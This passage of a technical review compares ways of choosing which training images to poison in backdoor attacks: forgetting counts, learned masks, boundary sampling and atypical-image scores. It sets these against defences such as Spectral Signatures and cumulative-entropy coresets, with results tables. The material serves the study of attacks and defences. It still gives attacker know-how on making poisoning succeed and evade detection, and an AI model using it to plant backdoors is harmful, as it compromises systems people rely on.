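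FUS++ averaged 92.3% attack success over the 16 training setups, the same as FUS and 5.2 points above random selection. It beat FUS in nine setups and lost in seven. It needed 50% to 65% fewer samples than random selection when the victim's setup matched the surrogate's, and about 20% to 60% fewer when it didn't. Li and colleagues describe FUS++ as an improvement in attack success, but at this mixing ratio the averages only support the claim that it matches FUS with much less computing.

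### Learning which images to poison

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, objected in 2023 that FUS never looks at most of the dataset. Their method gives each of the N training images a switch, mᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker poisons the image and 0 if not. The full list of switches is called the mask. If xᵢ is the clean image, yᵢ its true label, x̃ᵢ its triggered copy and t the target class, the training loss is

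(1/N) Σ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + mᵢ · ℓ(f_θ(x̃ᵢ), t) ]

where ℓ is the loss on a single image. The method looks for surrogate parameters θ that make this loss small and a mask that makes it large, which is why it is called a min-max game. The idea behind it is that a network that has managed to learn the backdoor from hard examples will also apply it to easier ones.

In practice the two sides take turns. The surrogate trains for one epoch with the current mask. Then the method ranks the images in each class by

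ℓ(f_θ(x̃ᵢ), t) − ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and poisons those at the top. An image gets a high score if the surrogate recognises the clean version easily but fails to put the triggered version in the target class. The method takes the same proportion of images from every class except the target, from which it takes none. After 15 turns it stops. That is 15 epochs of training in all, against 600 for FUS with its original settings, and every candidate gets a score on every turn.

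Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the larger ResNet-34 as the victim. They replaced the chosen images with poisoned ones, whereas Xia and colleagues kept the clean originals in the training set. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over three trials for a corner patch and for a blended picture.

| Poison count (share of the training set) | Patch: random | Patch: FUS | Patch: learned | Blended: random | Blended: FUS | Blended: learned |
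|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (0.054%) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 54 (0.108%) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| 108 (0.216%) | 62.6 | 64.7 | 76.4 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| 216 (0.432%) | 81.7 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| 432 (0.864%) | 89.2 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 97.5 |

Learned selection had its largest advantage at 108 poisoned images, where it beat random selection by about 14 points with either trigger. At 27 images it made no difference, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that so few samples can't implant the backdoor whichever ones the attacker picks. The gain also depends on the dataset and the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, with about 0.2% of the training set poisoned, learned selection raised the blended attack's success rate from 66.7% to 82.8%, but the patch attack's stayed at about 5%.

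FUS did much worse here than in its own paper. Its results ranged from 1.4 points below random selection to 4.8 points above it. Lower poisoning rates, a different victim network, and the switch from adding images to replacing them may account for some of the difference between the papers.

Part of the learned method's lead comes from its two simple rules about classes, which don't need a surrogate. With the patch trigger at 0.216% of the training set, the full method scored 80.6% in a separate test and FUS scored 68.0%. When Zhu and colleagues let the method pick from the target class and dropped the equal shares, its score fell to 71.5%, losing nearly three-quarters of its lead over FUS. With the other three triggers they tested, the rules accounted for about a third to a half of the lead. A random draw that followed these rules would be a fairer baseline than an unrestricted one, and might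 close much of the gap by itself.

### What a forgetting count measures

In ordinary training, how often a network forgets an image is closely related to how clear the image is. Toneva and colleagues found that the unforgettable images were typical of their class, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones were ambiguous or unusual. A network that has seen only clean data would probably be uncertain about many of the often-forgotten images. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors that pass from one model to another, counts forgetting events while a benign model trains, so the counts reflect how hard the images are with their clean labels.

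FUS scores an image after the trigger has been added and the label changed. For a truck relabeled "bird", its count reflects how hard it is for the network to keep classifying the image as a bird. This might be very hard for a sharp, typical photograph of a truck, because everything in it except the trigger indicates a truck. It might be easy for a blurry truck that already looks a bit like a bird. A clean model's uncertainty would rank these two images in the opposite order.

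When the target class is "truck", FUS prefers images of automobiles, so it does not simply pick the images least like the target. A forgetting event requires the network to classify a sample correctly and later get it wrong, so images near the boundary between two similar classes have more chances to be forgotten. A sample that the network never learns has no forgetting events, and FUS would discard it along with the easiest ones. Toneva and colleagues avoided this by ranking never-learned examples as the most forgotten. The difference hardly matters at a mixing ratio of 1% or more, where the network learns most of the samples, but at very low ratios it could lead FUS to discard the wrong images.

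A network can also learn a poisoned sample without using the trigger, by memorising that this particular truck is a "bird". This doesn't help the attacker, but the forgetting count doesn't distinguish it from learning the trigger. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for several scores, including forgetting, in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. In their work on program code, they compare a surrogate model's output with the trigger present and with it masked, and prefer samples where the trigger itself moves the output towards the target.

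There is some evidence that the best samples to poison need not be the ones the network forgets most often. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 0.306% of the training set with the blended trigger and counted forgetting events while the victim model trained on the images each method had chosen. They report that the network generalised the backdoor better from samples with few forgetting events, the reverse of what FUS assumes. Their method also favoured images that the surrogate classified confidently before the trigger was added.

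## How does selecting by model uncertainty compare with random selection?

An attacker computes a forgetting count by tracking a network as it trains on poisoned samples. A simpler method is to train a classifier on the clean data and measure how uncertain its prediction is for each image. He and colleagues use such an uncertainty score to poison images close to the target class, while Wu, Han and colleagues use a related score to favor images far from it.

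Both groups report an improvement over random selection. They can both be right, because He and colleagues mainly want the attack to survive a defence, while Wu, Han and colleagues measure success with no defence in place. Both groups use dirty-label attacks.

### Three measures of uncertainty

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and these probabilities sum to 1. Top-class confidence is the largest of them, and a low value means that the classifier is unsure. Entropy uses all of the probabilities:

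H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the classifier puts everything on one class, and highest when it rates all classes equally likely. With three classes the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The third measure is the gap between the true class y and the target class t:

gap = |p_y − p_t|

Suppose the attacker's target is "truck" and the three images below are all automobiles. The third class is "ship".

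| Image | Automobile (true) | Truck (target) | Ship | Top-class confidence | Entropy (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

B and C are almost equally uncertain by the first two measures, and only the gap separates them. The classifier divides most of its probability between automobile and truck for B, but between automobile and ship for C, with only 5% on truck. An attacker who wanted images close to the target class and ranked them by entropy would take C almost as readily as B. This problem gets worse with ten classes, because an automobile can resemble any of the eight classes other than its own and the target.

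The gap can also be misleading. If the classifier gives an image of an automobile probabilities of 0.02 for automobile, 0.01 for truck and 0.97 for ship, the gap is only 0.01, smaller than B's, yet the image is nowhere near the boundary between automobiles and trucks. A small gap is informative only if the true class and the target class together have most of the probability.

With two classes, all three measures rank images the same way, by how far p, the probability of the true class, is from one half. The gap, for example, is |2p − 1|.

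### Poisoning images near the decision boundary

At the decision boundary between the true class and the target class, the two probabilities are equal, so the gap is zero. He et al. therefore look for images with a small gap, a method they call confidence-driven boundary sampling. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean training set, calculates the gap for each image, and poisons every image whose gap is at most a threshold ε. In the main experiments, the surrogate is a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs.

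On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues report that a threshold of ε = 0.2 selects 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. Choosing ε to select a fixed number of images is the same as taking those with the smallest gaps. Only about one in 450 images outside the target class is selected, so the surrogate's predictions are confident for nearly all of the others.

The published steps check every image in the training set, including those in the target class. For these images, y equals t, so the gap is always zero and all 5,000 would qualify. The count of 100 implies that the experiments excluded the target class, and anyone who reimplements the method has to do the same.

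Scoring images by uncertainty takes one training run and one pass over the images, while FUS takes ten training runs with its original settings. The choice of surrogate model seems to matter only moderately. When He and colleagues selected 100 images with ResNet-18 and 100 with VGG-16, 67 images were on both lists. Two independent random draws of 100 from 45,000 would usually have none in common.

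### Why random picks stand out

He and colleagues looked for the weakness of random selection in the network's latent space. Just before its final classification step, a network calculates a long list of numbers for each image, which is the image's position in latent space. Images that the network treats as similar have nearby positions. When BadNets and blended attacks used random selection, most of the poisoned samples formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. Several defences search for this kind of cluster.

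To find the cause, He and colleagues measured how far the original of each poisoned image lies from the centre of its true class in a clean network, and how far the triggered version lies from the centre of the target class in the backdoored network. Images that started closer to the centre of their own class tended to end up farther from the target class. Random selection mostly picks images near the centre of their class, like A in the example, because most images are there.

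Images near the boundary should also look less suspicious to a defender who checks labels. Suppose the defender uses a trusted classifier to score each label by −ln p, where p is the label's predicted probability. With the new label "truck", A scores 4.6 and B scores 0.8. A defender who inspected the highest-scoring images first would reach A long before B. People might also be slower to question B's label, though they may not find the same images ambiguous as the classifier does.

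### A simplified model of the trade-off

He and colleagues also analyse a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, leaving the widest possible margin on each side. They assume that each class fills a disc of radius r in a two-dimensional latent space, with the target class centred at the origin and the other at μ. The attacker poisons a single image x, and the trigger shifts it by a fixed vector a, to x̃ = x + a.

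To measure how much the poisoned sample stands out, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a point's distance from the centre of a class with the spread of that class. With many clean samples, its square approaches

d² = 4‖x̃‖² / r²

so a poisoned sample that lands closer to the centre of the target class is less of an outlier. They also show that attack success increases with

‖a‖ cos φ − ‖x̃ − μ‖/2 − r/2

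where φ is the angle between the trigger's shift and the line from μ to x̃. This formula comes from the position of the new decision boundary. The machine has to put x̃ on the target side, so it draws the line halfway between x̃ and the nearest edge of the original class. At test time the trigger shifts the whole class by a, and the attack succeeds for the part of the disc that crosses the line.

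For example, suppose r = 1, the centres are 4 units apart, and the trigger shifts every image 1 unit straight towards the target class.

| Position of the clean image | Distance of x̃ from its own centre | Distance of x̃ from the target centre | d² | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near its own centre (0.2 towards the target) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 31 | 44% |
| On the edge facing the target | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16 | 20% |

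Choosing the image on the edge halves the outlier score but cuts attack success by more than half. Even this image is easy to spot, because clean images in the target class have a d² of at most 4.

Even without a defence, the attacker may not do best by choosing images as deep in the class as possible. An image 0.5 units behind its class's centre would land 0.5 units in front of it, still inside the class. No straight line can separate the mislabelled point from its neighbours, and with enough clean data it has almost no effect on the machine. He et al. use this case to argue that images near the boundary can sometimes be more effective as well as harder to detect.

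The model assumes two separate classes of the same shape, one poisoned sample, and a trigger that shifts every image by the same amount. It also holds the latent space fixed, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A real network changes its latent space as it learns the trigger, and can move triggered images of every kind towards the target class. The analysis explains why a trade-off is likely, but not how large it will be in a deep network.

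### Results with and without a defence

He and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. The surrogate and victim models were both ResNet-18. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over five runs.

| Defence | What it does | BadNets: random | BadNets: boundary | Blended: random | Blended: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 99.9 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
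| Spectral Signatures | Removes outliers in latent space | 0.5 | 20.2 | 43.7 | 55.7 |
| SPECTRE | Does the same with more robust statistics | 0.9 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 24.2 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Isolates samples with very low loss, then unlearns them | 16.8 | 31.3 | 57.2 | 65.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger from the trained model | 1.1 | 24.6 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| SCAn | Analyses how images vary within each class | 0.7 | 23.5 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
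| Fine-Pruning | Removes dormant neurons | 75.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 80.4 |

Without a defence, boundary sampling was worse than random selection for both triggers, as the simplified model predicts. Spectral Signatures almost eliminated the BadNets attack when the poisoned images were selected randomly, but with boundary sampling, 20.2% of triggered images still fooled the network (another table in the paper gives 23.2%). That is a large relative gain for the attacker, but the defence still stopped most of the attack. He and colleagues also set the number of images that Spectral Signatures removes using the poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

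Boundary sampling has little or no advantage over random selection where the defence doesn't work well. Neural Cleanse and SCAn barely affected the randomly selected blended attack, so boundary sampling had little to protect against and still did worse than random selection, by 6.1 percentage points under SCAn. Fine-Pruning left both triggers mostly intact, and boundary sampling beat random selection by only 0.9 points with the blended trigger.

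Boundary sampling also helped less when the victim used a different network from the surrogate. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim, it raised attack success under Spectral Signatures from 1.9% to 11.8% for BadNets and from 16.5% to 21.5% for the blended trigger. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, BadNets success rose only from 0.6% to 6.5%. In most of these experiments, boundary sampling somewhat weakened a good defence but rarely restored the attack to near its original strength.

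Xia and colleagues designed FUS to make attacks more effective. Without a defence, it matched random selection for BadNets and beat it by 3.4 points for the blended trigger. Under Spectral Signatures, its attack success rate was 4.7% for BadNets and 42.6% for the blended trigger, so selecting for effectiveness gave the attacks little protection against this defence.

### How close to the boundary?

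The images closest to the boundary are not the best choice. He and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3 with 50 poisoned images and the BadNets trigger, drawing 50 at random when more images qualified. A threshold of 0.1 gave lower success both with and without defences. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.3 gave higher success without a defence, but the resulting attacks were easier to defend against.

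They then tried two compromises with 100 images. One skips the images closest to the boundary and uses those with gaps between 0.07 and 0.25. The other combines 70% boundary images with 30% random ones. For BadNets, the 70/30 mixture raised success without a defence from 93.6% to 98.5%, recovering most of what boundary sampling had lost. Success under Spectral Signatures fell only from 20.2% to 17.5%, so the mixture kept most of boundary sampling's advantage against that defence.

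Poisoning more images also offsets boundary sampling's lower success rate, but slowly. Without a defence, boundary sampling reached 91.8% success with 50 images, 96.7% with 250 and 98.4% with 500, while random selection reached 99.9% with only 100. Under the Spectral Signatures defence, boundary sampling's success rose from 18.7% with 50 images to 24.2% with 500. He and colleagues suggest that poisoning more images brings in some that are farther from the boundary, which strengthen the attack but are easier to detect.

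The size of the pool matters for the same reason. An attacker who could alter only 10% of CIFAR-10 and poisoned a tenth of those images would also have 500 poisoned images. Under Spectral Signatures, boundary sampling from this smaller pool gave 15.7% and random selection gave 1.2%. Boundary sampling from the full training set gave 24.2%. A smaller pool contains fewer images near the boundary, so the attacker has to use some that are farther away.

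He and colleagues also report higher clean accuracy with boundary sampling than with random selection, 95.1% against 92.5% for the BadNets trigger. They argue that poisoning images near the boundary changes the boundary less. But 100 random images out of 50,000 seem unlikely to lower accuracy by around three percentage points. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images poisoned by BadNets and got 94.5% accuracy, compared with 94.6% on clean data. Differences in training may explain more of the 2.6-point gap than the choice of images does.

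### Poisoning images far from the target class

Wu, Han and colleagues reason that a useful poisoned sample should change the network a lot. The network can learn a triggered image's new label with little adjustment if the image already looks like the target class, but has to change more if it looks nothing like that class. They expect the larger change to create a larger region of inputs that activate the backdoor.

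They measure this with the representation distance. For a triggered image x′,

RD(x′) = ‖f(x′) − y′‖₂

where f(x′) is the list of class probabilities and y′ is a list with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The score is 0 when the network is certain of the target class, and √2 (about 1.41) when it is certain of another class.

The formula is a proxy for the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a sample affects the network's parameters in a training step. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's raw output scores is exactly f(x′) − y′. The full gradient also depends on how those scores change with each parameter. The representation distance leaves that part out, so it takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

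If the network gave the triggered copies of A, B and C the probabilities in the earlier table, the scores would be 1.39, 0.74 and 1.16. The attacker would prefer A, then C, then B, which is the reverse of the order under boundary sampling. Representation distance measures how wrong the network is about the label the attacker wants, rather than how uncertain it is, since A scores highest and the network is least uncertain about it.

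Boundary sampling trains its surrogate only on clean images, while Wu, Han and colleagues train their scoring network on data that already contains poisoned samples and stop after six epochs. Their search works like FUS, with ten rounds of scoring and replacement, but it discards the samples with the lowest representation distance and replaces fewer of them, starting with about 30% instead of half.

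The table compares the search with random selection on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 for both scoring and the attack. It lists the average attack success rate (%) at each poisoning rate, which is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned.

| Poison count (poisoning rate) | Random | Representation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (0.07%) | 85.7 | 94.0 |
| 40 (0.08%) | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| 45 (0.09%) | 90.9 | 98.0 |
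| 50 (0.10%) | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| 55 (0.11%) | 92.7 | 98.9 |

The paper's table gives rates ten times higher, but its graphs use the lower ones, so the table probably has a misprint. The average gain is 6.5 percentage points. The method's average stayed above random selection with every batch size, optimiser and learning rate tested for the scoring network, although individual runs sometimes varied a lot. The method did about as well as selecting by forgetting events at the higher poisoning rates and better at the lowest. Wu, Han and colleagues suggest that forgetting counts are too coarse for small sets because they can only be whole numbers.

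The uncertainty score works only early in training. With 50 poisoned images, the method did worse than random selection once the scoring network had trained for more than about 15 epochs. Wu, Han and colleagues explain that by then the network has fitted the most influential samples, so those samples get low scores. A high score late in training may mark an image that the network can't learn. An attacker who trained the scoring network to completion, as is normal, could therefore do worse than by choosing images at random.

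The search also scores at most 185 of the 50,000 training images. It starts with 50 random poisoned samples, replaces at most 15 in each of ten rounds, and, as in FUS, adds the last replacements to the final set without scoring them. The method therefore repeatedly removes images that are too close to the target class, but doesn't find the farthest ones in the dataset. This is a much milder form of selection than boundary sampling, which chooses the images with the 100 smallest gaps in the dataset.

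### The same preference in brain signals

One of the methods in *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) closely resembles selecting images far from the target class. The paper attacks brain–computer interface classifiers that interpret electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The trigger is a faint, regular pulse. The method trains a classifier on the clean recordings, then poisons the recordings outside the target class that it classifies with the least uncertainty (lowest entropy).

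They reason that relabelling a recording the classifier is sure about distorts the decision boundary most, and that a trigger able to override a confident prediction should also override less confident ones. Their tasks had only two classes, so the recordings with the lowest entropy also had the largest gap between the two class probabilities. Selecting them is therefore the exact opposite of boundary sampling.

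With 5% of the training recordings poisoned, minimum-entropy selection raised average attack success across four datasets from 82.8% to 91.2% for one network, from 68.1% to 86.6% for a second, and from 27.0% to 46.1% for a third. The advantage shrank as the poisoning rate rose.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a method that ignored the classifier's confidence. They grouped the recordings into clusters and poisoned the one nearest the centre of each cluster. This gave 89.0%, 86.4% and 57.9% on the three networks, which is about as good as choosing low-entropy recordings for the first two and much better for the third. Combining low entropy with a preference for unusual recordings gave 92.6%, 89.0% and 61.9%. The recordings the classifier is most confident about may lack variety, like the lowest-curvature images that Li and colleagues tried.

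### Do the two approaches conflict?

The papers by He and colleagues and by Wu, Han and colleagues give opposite advice about which images to poison, but their results are mostly consistent. When there is no defence, images far from the target class tend to make a stronger attack. The gains from representation distance and minimum entropy support this, as do the weaker attacks that He and colleagues report with boundary sampling. The simplified model from He and colleagues also contains the mechanism that Wu, Han and colleagues have in mind, since a poisoned sample that lands closer to the centre of its own class pulls the decision boundary farther into that class.

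Distance can't fully explain a strong attack, though. FUS tends to pick automobiles when the target class is "truck", and it still beats random selection when no defence is used. But this preference doesn't show where the chosen images lie within the automobile class. They may be automobiles that the network finds hard to classify as trucks even with the trigger, in which case selecting for high representation distance would favour them too.

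Wu, Han and colleagues try to avoid detection by poisoning fewer images, and they measure how well the attack works with that smaller number. He and colleagues hold the number fixed and measure how much of the attack survives. An image that changes the network a lot when relabeled is also likely to look out of place among the other images with its new label, so it is hard to find images that both make the attack work with fewer poisoned images and avoid detection.

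The better method for an attacker depends on how likely the victim is to use a defence. Suppose the attacker thinks the victim will use Spectral Signatures with probability q and otherwise no defence. For the BadNets trigger with 100 images, expected success in percent is 99.9(1 − q) + 0.5q for random selection and 93.6(1 − q) + 20.2q for boundary sampling, so boundary sampling is better when q is above about 0.24. The threshold is about 0.21 for the blended trigger and only 0.08 for BadNets with the 70/30 mixture.

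Which selection method works better depends on the defence. If the victim uses either Neural Cleanse or no defence, and the attacker uses the blended trigger, random selection is slightly better at every value of q. No single method is best for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's defences, and the mixture is probably a sensible compromise.

### How defenders use uncertainty

Defenders can also rank training images by the network's uncertainty and keep the most uncertain ones as likely clean data. A trigger is usually much easier to learn than the ordinary features of a class, so uncertainty falls quickly on poisoned samples but stays high for longer on many clean images.

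Zhao and Wressnegger use this difference to choose a coreset, a smaller set of images that can stand in for the full training set. The defender doesn't need any trusted clean images. The basic method is to train a network on the poisoned data, measure each image's entropy, and keep the images with high entropy. They found that a measurement from a single epoch was unreliable, particularly late in training, when the network is sure about most clean images too. They therefore average the entropy over many epochs:

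CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ [Hₜ(x) − min Hₜ] / [max Hₜ − min Hₜ]

Here Hₜ(x) is the entropy of image x after epoch t, and the minimum and maximum are over all training images in that epoch. Entropies generally fall as training continues, but the scaling gives each epoch equal weight. Zhao and Wressnegger call the result cumulative entropy.

The choice of uncertainty measure also matters here. Selecting by entropy or by the margin between the two most likely classes, each averaged over epochs, excluded nearly all of the poisoned samples from a blended attack, but selecting by average top-class confidence did not.

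Subtler triggers take longer to learn, so the poisoned samples remain uncertain for longer and entropy alone lets some of them through. The full defence therefore has several stages:

1. The network trains on all the data for 10 epochs. The average entropy of the images it classifies correctly sets a threshold, and the number of images above the threshold becomes the size of the coreset.
2. Over the next 40 epochs, the network continues to train on all the data. After each epoch it partly unlearns the images with above-average entropy, and the defender then updates every image's cumulative entropy.
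3. The defender keeps the images with the highest cumulative entropy and trains a new network on them from scratch.

The defender makes the network unlearn an image by training it on that image with a much less definite label. On CIFAR-10, the labelled class gets a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine gets 0.09. This keeps the network uncertain about difficult clean images and widens the difference between them and the poisoned samples.

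Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks. Seven poisoned 5% of the training set (2,500 images), and the eighth was a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class, also 2,500 images. All eight had success rates of at least 95% without a defence. With the defence, the average success rate was 1.8% and the highest was 5.7%, while average clean accuracy was unchanged at 94.4%. The coresets contained about 54% to 58% of the data. The whole procedure took slightly less time than ordinary training because the final network trained on fewer images. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the highest success rate was 7.9%.

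The most successful attack on CIFAR-10 was an adaptive version of the blended trigger, designed to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. About 150 images in its coreset (0.54%) were poisoned. That is often enough for a strong attack, but the success rate here was only 5.7%. This may be because the network learns least about the trigger from the poisoned samples it stays uncertain about throughout training.

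The attacker and the defender measure different kinds of uncertainty. Boundary sampling uses a clean network's uncertainty about the original image, while cumulative entropy reflects the uncertainty of a network that is learning the triggered image with its new label. As with forgetting counts, the two measures can rank images in opposite orders. The network might learn B very quickly, leading the defender to discard it, but remain uncertain about A for longer.

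Against Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that isolates the 1% of training samples with the lowest loss, boundary sampling raised success from 16.8% to 31.3% for BadNets and from 57.2% to 65.7% for the blended trigger. By the reasoning above, it should instead do badly against defences that look for samples the network learns quickly. Either boundary images take longer to learn than their probabilities suggest, or they are harder to distinguish from easy clean images of the target class.

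Representation distance is more directly connected to this kind of defence. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried selecting clean images with EL2N, a score that measures the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and an image's label. For a poisoned sample with the target label, EL2N has the same formula as representation distance, although Zhao and Wressnegger add up the score over many epochs. Wu, Han and colleagues select poisoned samples with high scores to strengthen the attack. Because a defender who uses EL2N treats a high score as a sign of clean data, their selection might also help poisoned samples get past that defender. EL2N held the blended attack to between 2% and 6% success, but it failed against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

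The poisoning rate affects this defence because a network learns a trigger more slowly from fewer examples. When Zhao and Wressnegger lowered the rate from 5% to 1% of the training set, clean and poisoned samples differed less in the early epochs and a few more poisoned samples got into the coreset, but attack success stayed below 5%. Boundary sampling's main results are for a rate of 0.2%, which gives the network only 100 examples of the trigger.

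## Why do uncertain images help more when labels stay unchanged?

In a dirty-label attack, poisoning images close to the target class weakens the attack unless the victim uses a defence. In a clean-label attack, poisoning images that are hard to classify strengthens the attack, often by tens of percentage points. These seemingly contradictory findings may have the same cause.

### Why a correct label gets in the way

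Turner and colleagues argue that a network has little need to associate the trigger with the class "truck" when it can recognize a truck by its wheels and cab. They also point out that ordinary training adjusts a network most on the examples it gets wrong.

Representation distance roughly indicates how large this adjustment is. In the earlier example, it was 1.39 for automobile A, relabelled "truck". For a typical truck with probabilities of 0.97 for truck, 0.02 for automobile and 0.01 for ship, it is 0.04, about 37 times smaller. Once the network can recognise trucks, a typical clean-label image does little to make it learn anything else, including the trigger.

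Poisoning more images doesn't always help. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tests clean-label versions of WaNet and ISSBA, two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image, on a dataset of 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. Both attacks failed on both networks, even with triggers on 400 of the 500 images in the target class (0.8% of the training set).

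The trigger becomes useful to the network when the rest of the image is a poor guide to the label. *Silent Killer* (2023) similarly explains that a model relies on added features unless it easily finds the image's own features, which let it reach a low loss without the added ones. Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify by using a generative network to blend each one slightly towards another class, or by shifting its pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise a separate classifier's loss as much as possible. An attacker who selects samples instead looks for images that are already hard to classify and adds only the trigger.

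### Loss, gradient norm and forgetting

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, ranked the images of the target class by three scores and poisoned the highest-ranked ones. All three need a surrogate model trained on the clean dataset. For an image x with label y, they are:

- the loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the surrogate's probability for the image's own label
- the gradient norm, ‖∇_θ L(x, y)‖₂, which measures how strongly the image would change the surrogate's parameters θ in one training step
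- the number of forgetting events during the surrogate's training

Unlike in FUS, the surrogate sees clean images with their true labels, so the forgetting count shows how hard each image is in itself.

A fourth score, EL2N, uses the same calculation as representation distance, but the attacker applies it to the clean image and its true label. The table compares these scores with entropy for three imaginary trucks.

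| Image | Truck (true) | Automobile | Ship | Entropy (nats) | Loss | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Undecided truck | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Misclassified truck | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.33 |

Entropy ranks the truck with the uncertain prediction first, while loss and EL2N rank the misclassified truck first. "Uncertain" therefore only loosely describes the images that clean-label attackers look for. Loss and EL2N favour images whose true label the classifier gives a low probability, including those it misclassifies with high confidence.

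Zhixiao Wu and colleagues retested all three of Gao's scores on CIFAR-10 in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 500 images (10% of the target class and 1% of the training set). Besides BadNets and the blended trigger, they used two faint triggers that reduce the number of colour shades in an image. The table gives attack success rates (%).

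| Selection | BadNets | Blended | Fewer shades of blue | Fewer shades of every colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 53.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 52.7 | 59.4 | 28.0 | 47.9 |
| Gradient norm | 52.6 | 58.5 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| Forgetting events | 71.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 78.1 |

The two faint triggers almost never work when the poisoned images are chosen at random, but they succeed about three times in four when often-forgotten images are chosen. In the dirty-label experiments, random selection usually gave a working attack already, and a better choice of images only improved it.

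On CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 images, targeted selection helped less when the attacker poisoned more of the class. With 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set), selecting by forgetting events raised BadNets success from 7.5% to 59.4%. With 250 images, success rose from 51.5% to 79.7%. The gain is smaller because an attacker who poisons half of a class has to include many easier images.

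Nguyen and colleagues also re-ran selection by loss on CIFAR-10, again with 10% of the target class poisoned. Success for BadNets rose 43 points, from 45.0% to 87.6%, whereas Zhixiao Wu and colleagues found a 15-point gain with the same number of images. The surrogate's training may explain part of the difference, though neither paper tests this. A network trained to completion has a loss near zero on almost every training image, so loss barely distinguishes them. Wu, Han and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored dirty-label samples late in training. Forgetting counts accumulate throughout training, so they should be less affected.

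### Finding atypical images with a pretrained model

Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies only the target class and so can't train an ordinary surrogate model. They first used full access to the data to check that difficulty matters. They ranked the images in one CIFAR-10 class by difficulty, as measured by EL2N, and drew the poisoned images from those above the 0th, 30th, 60th or 90th percentile. The attack succeeded more often as the images got harder.

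They then replaced EL2N with a score that needs no other classes. A pretrained network turns each image of the target class into a list of features, z. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their features, and an image's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(z, zᵢ)]

The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are least like the rest of the class. The main experiments used k = 50 and features from VICReg, a network trained without labels on ImageNet photographs. For one CIFAR-10 class, the correlation between this score and EL2N was 0.50, so atypical images are often hard ones, but the two rankings differ a lot.

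The table compares the attack success rates (%) of random selection and this method when 10% of the target class is poisoned. SIG is a trigger of faint wavy stripes across the whole image. ViT is a transformer, a very different kind of network from the other two.

| Dataset and victim | BadNets: random | BadNets: atypical | Blended: random | Blended: atypical | SIG: random | SIG: atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
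| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.0 | 91.7 | 37.6 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 23.8 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 11.3 | 47.2 | 23.1 | 38.6 | 35.6 | 45.0 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG-19 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 26.4 | 29.8 | 33.9 | 42.7 |

Atypical images did better in all fifteen comparisons, by 3 to 47 points. Features from a network trained on ImageNet with labels worked even better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, reaching 92.1%, 60.9% and 85.4% for the three triggers.

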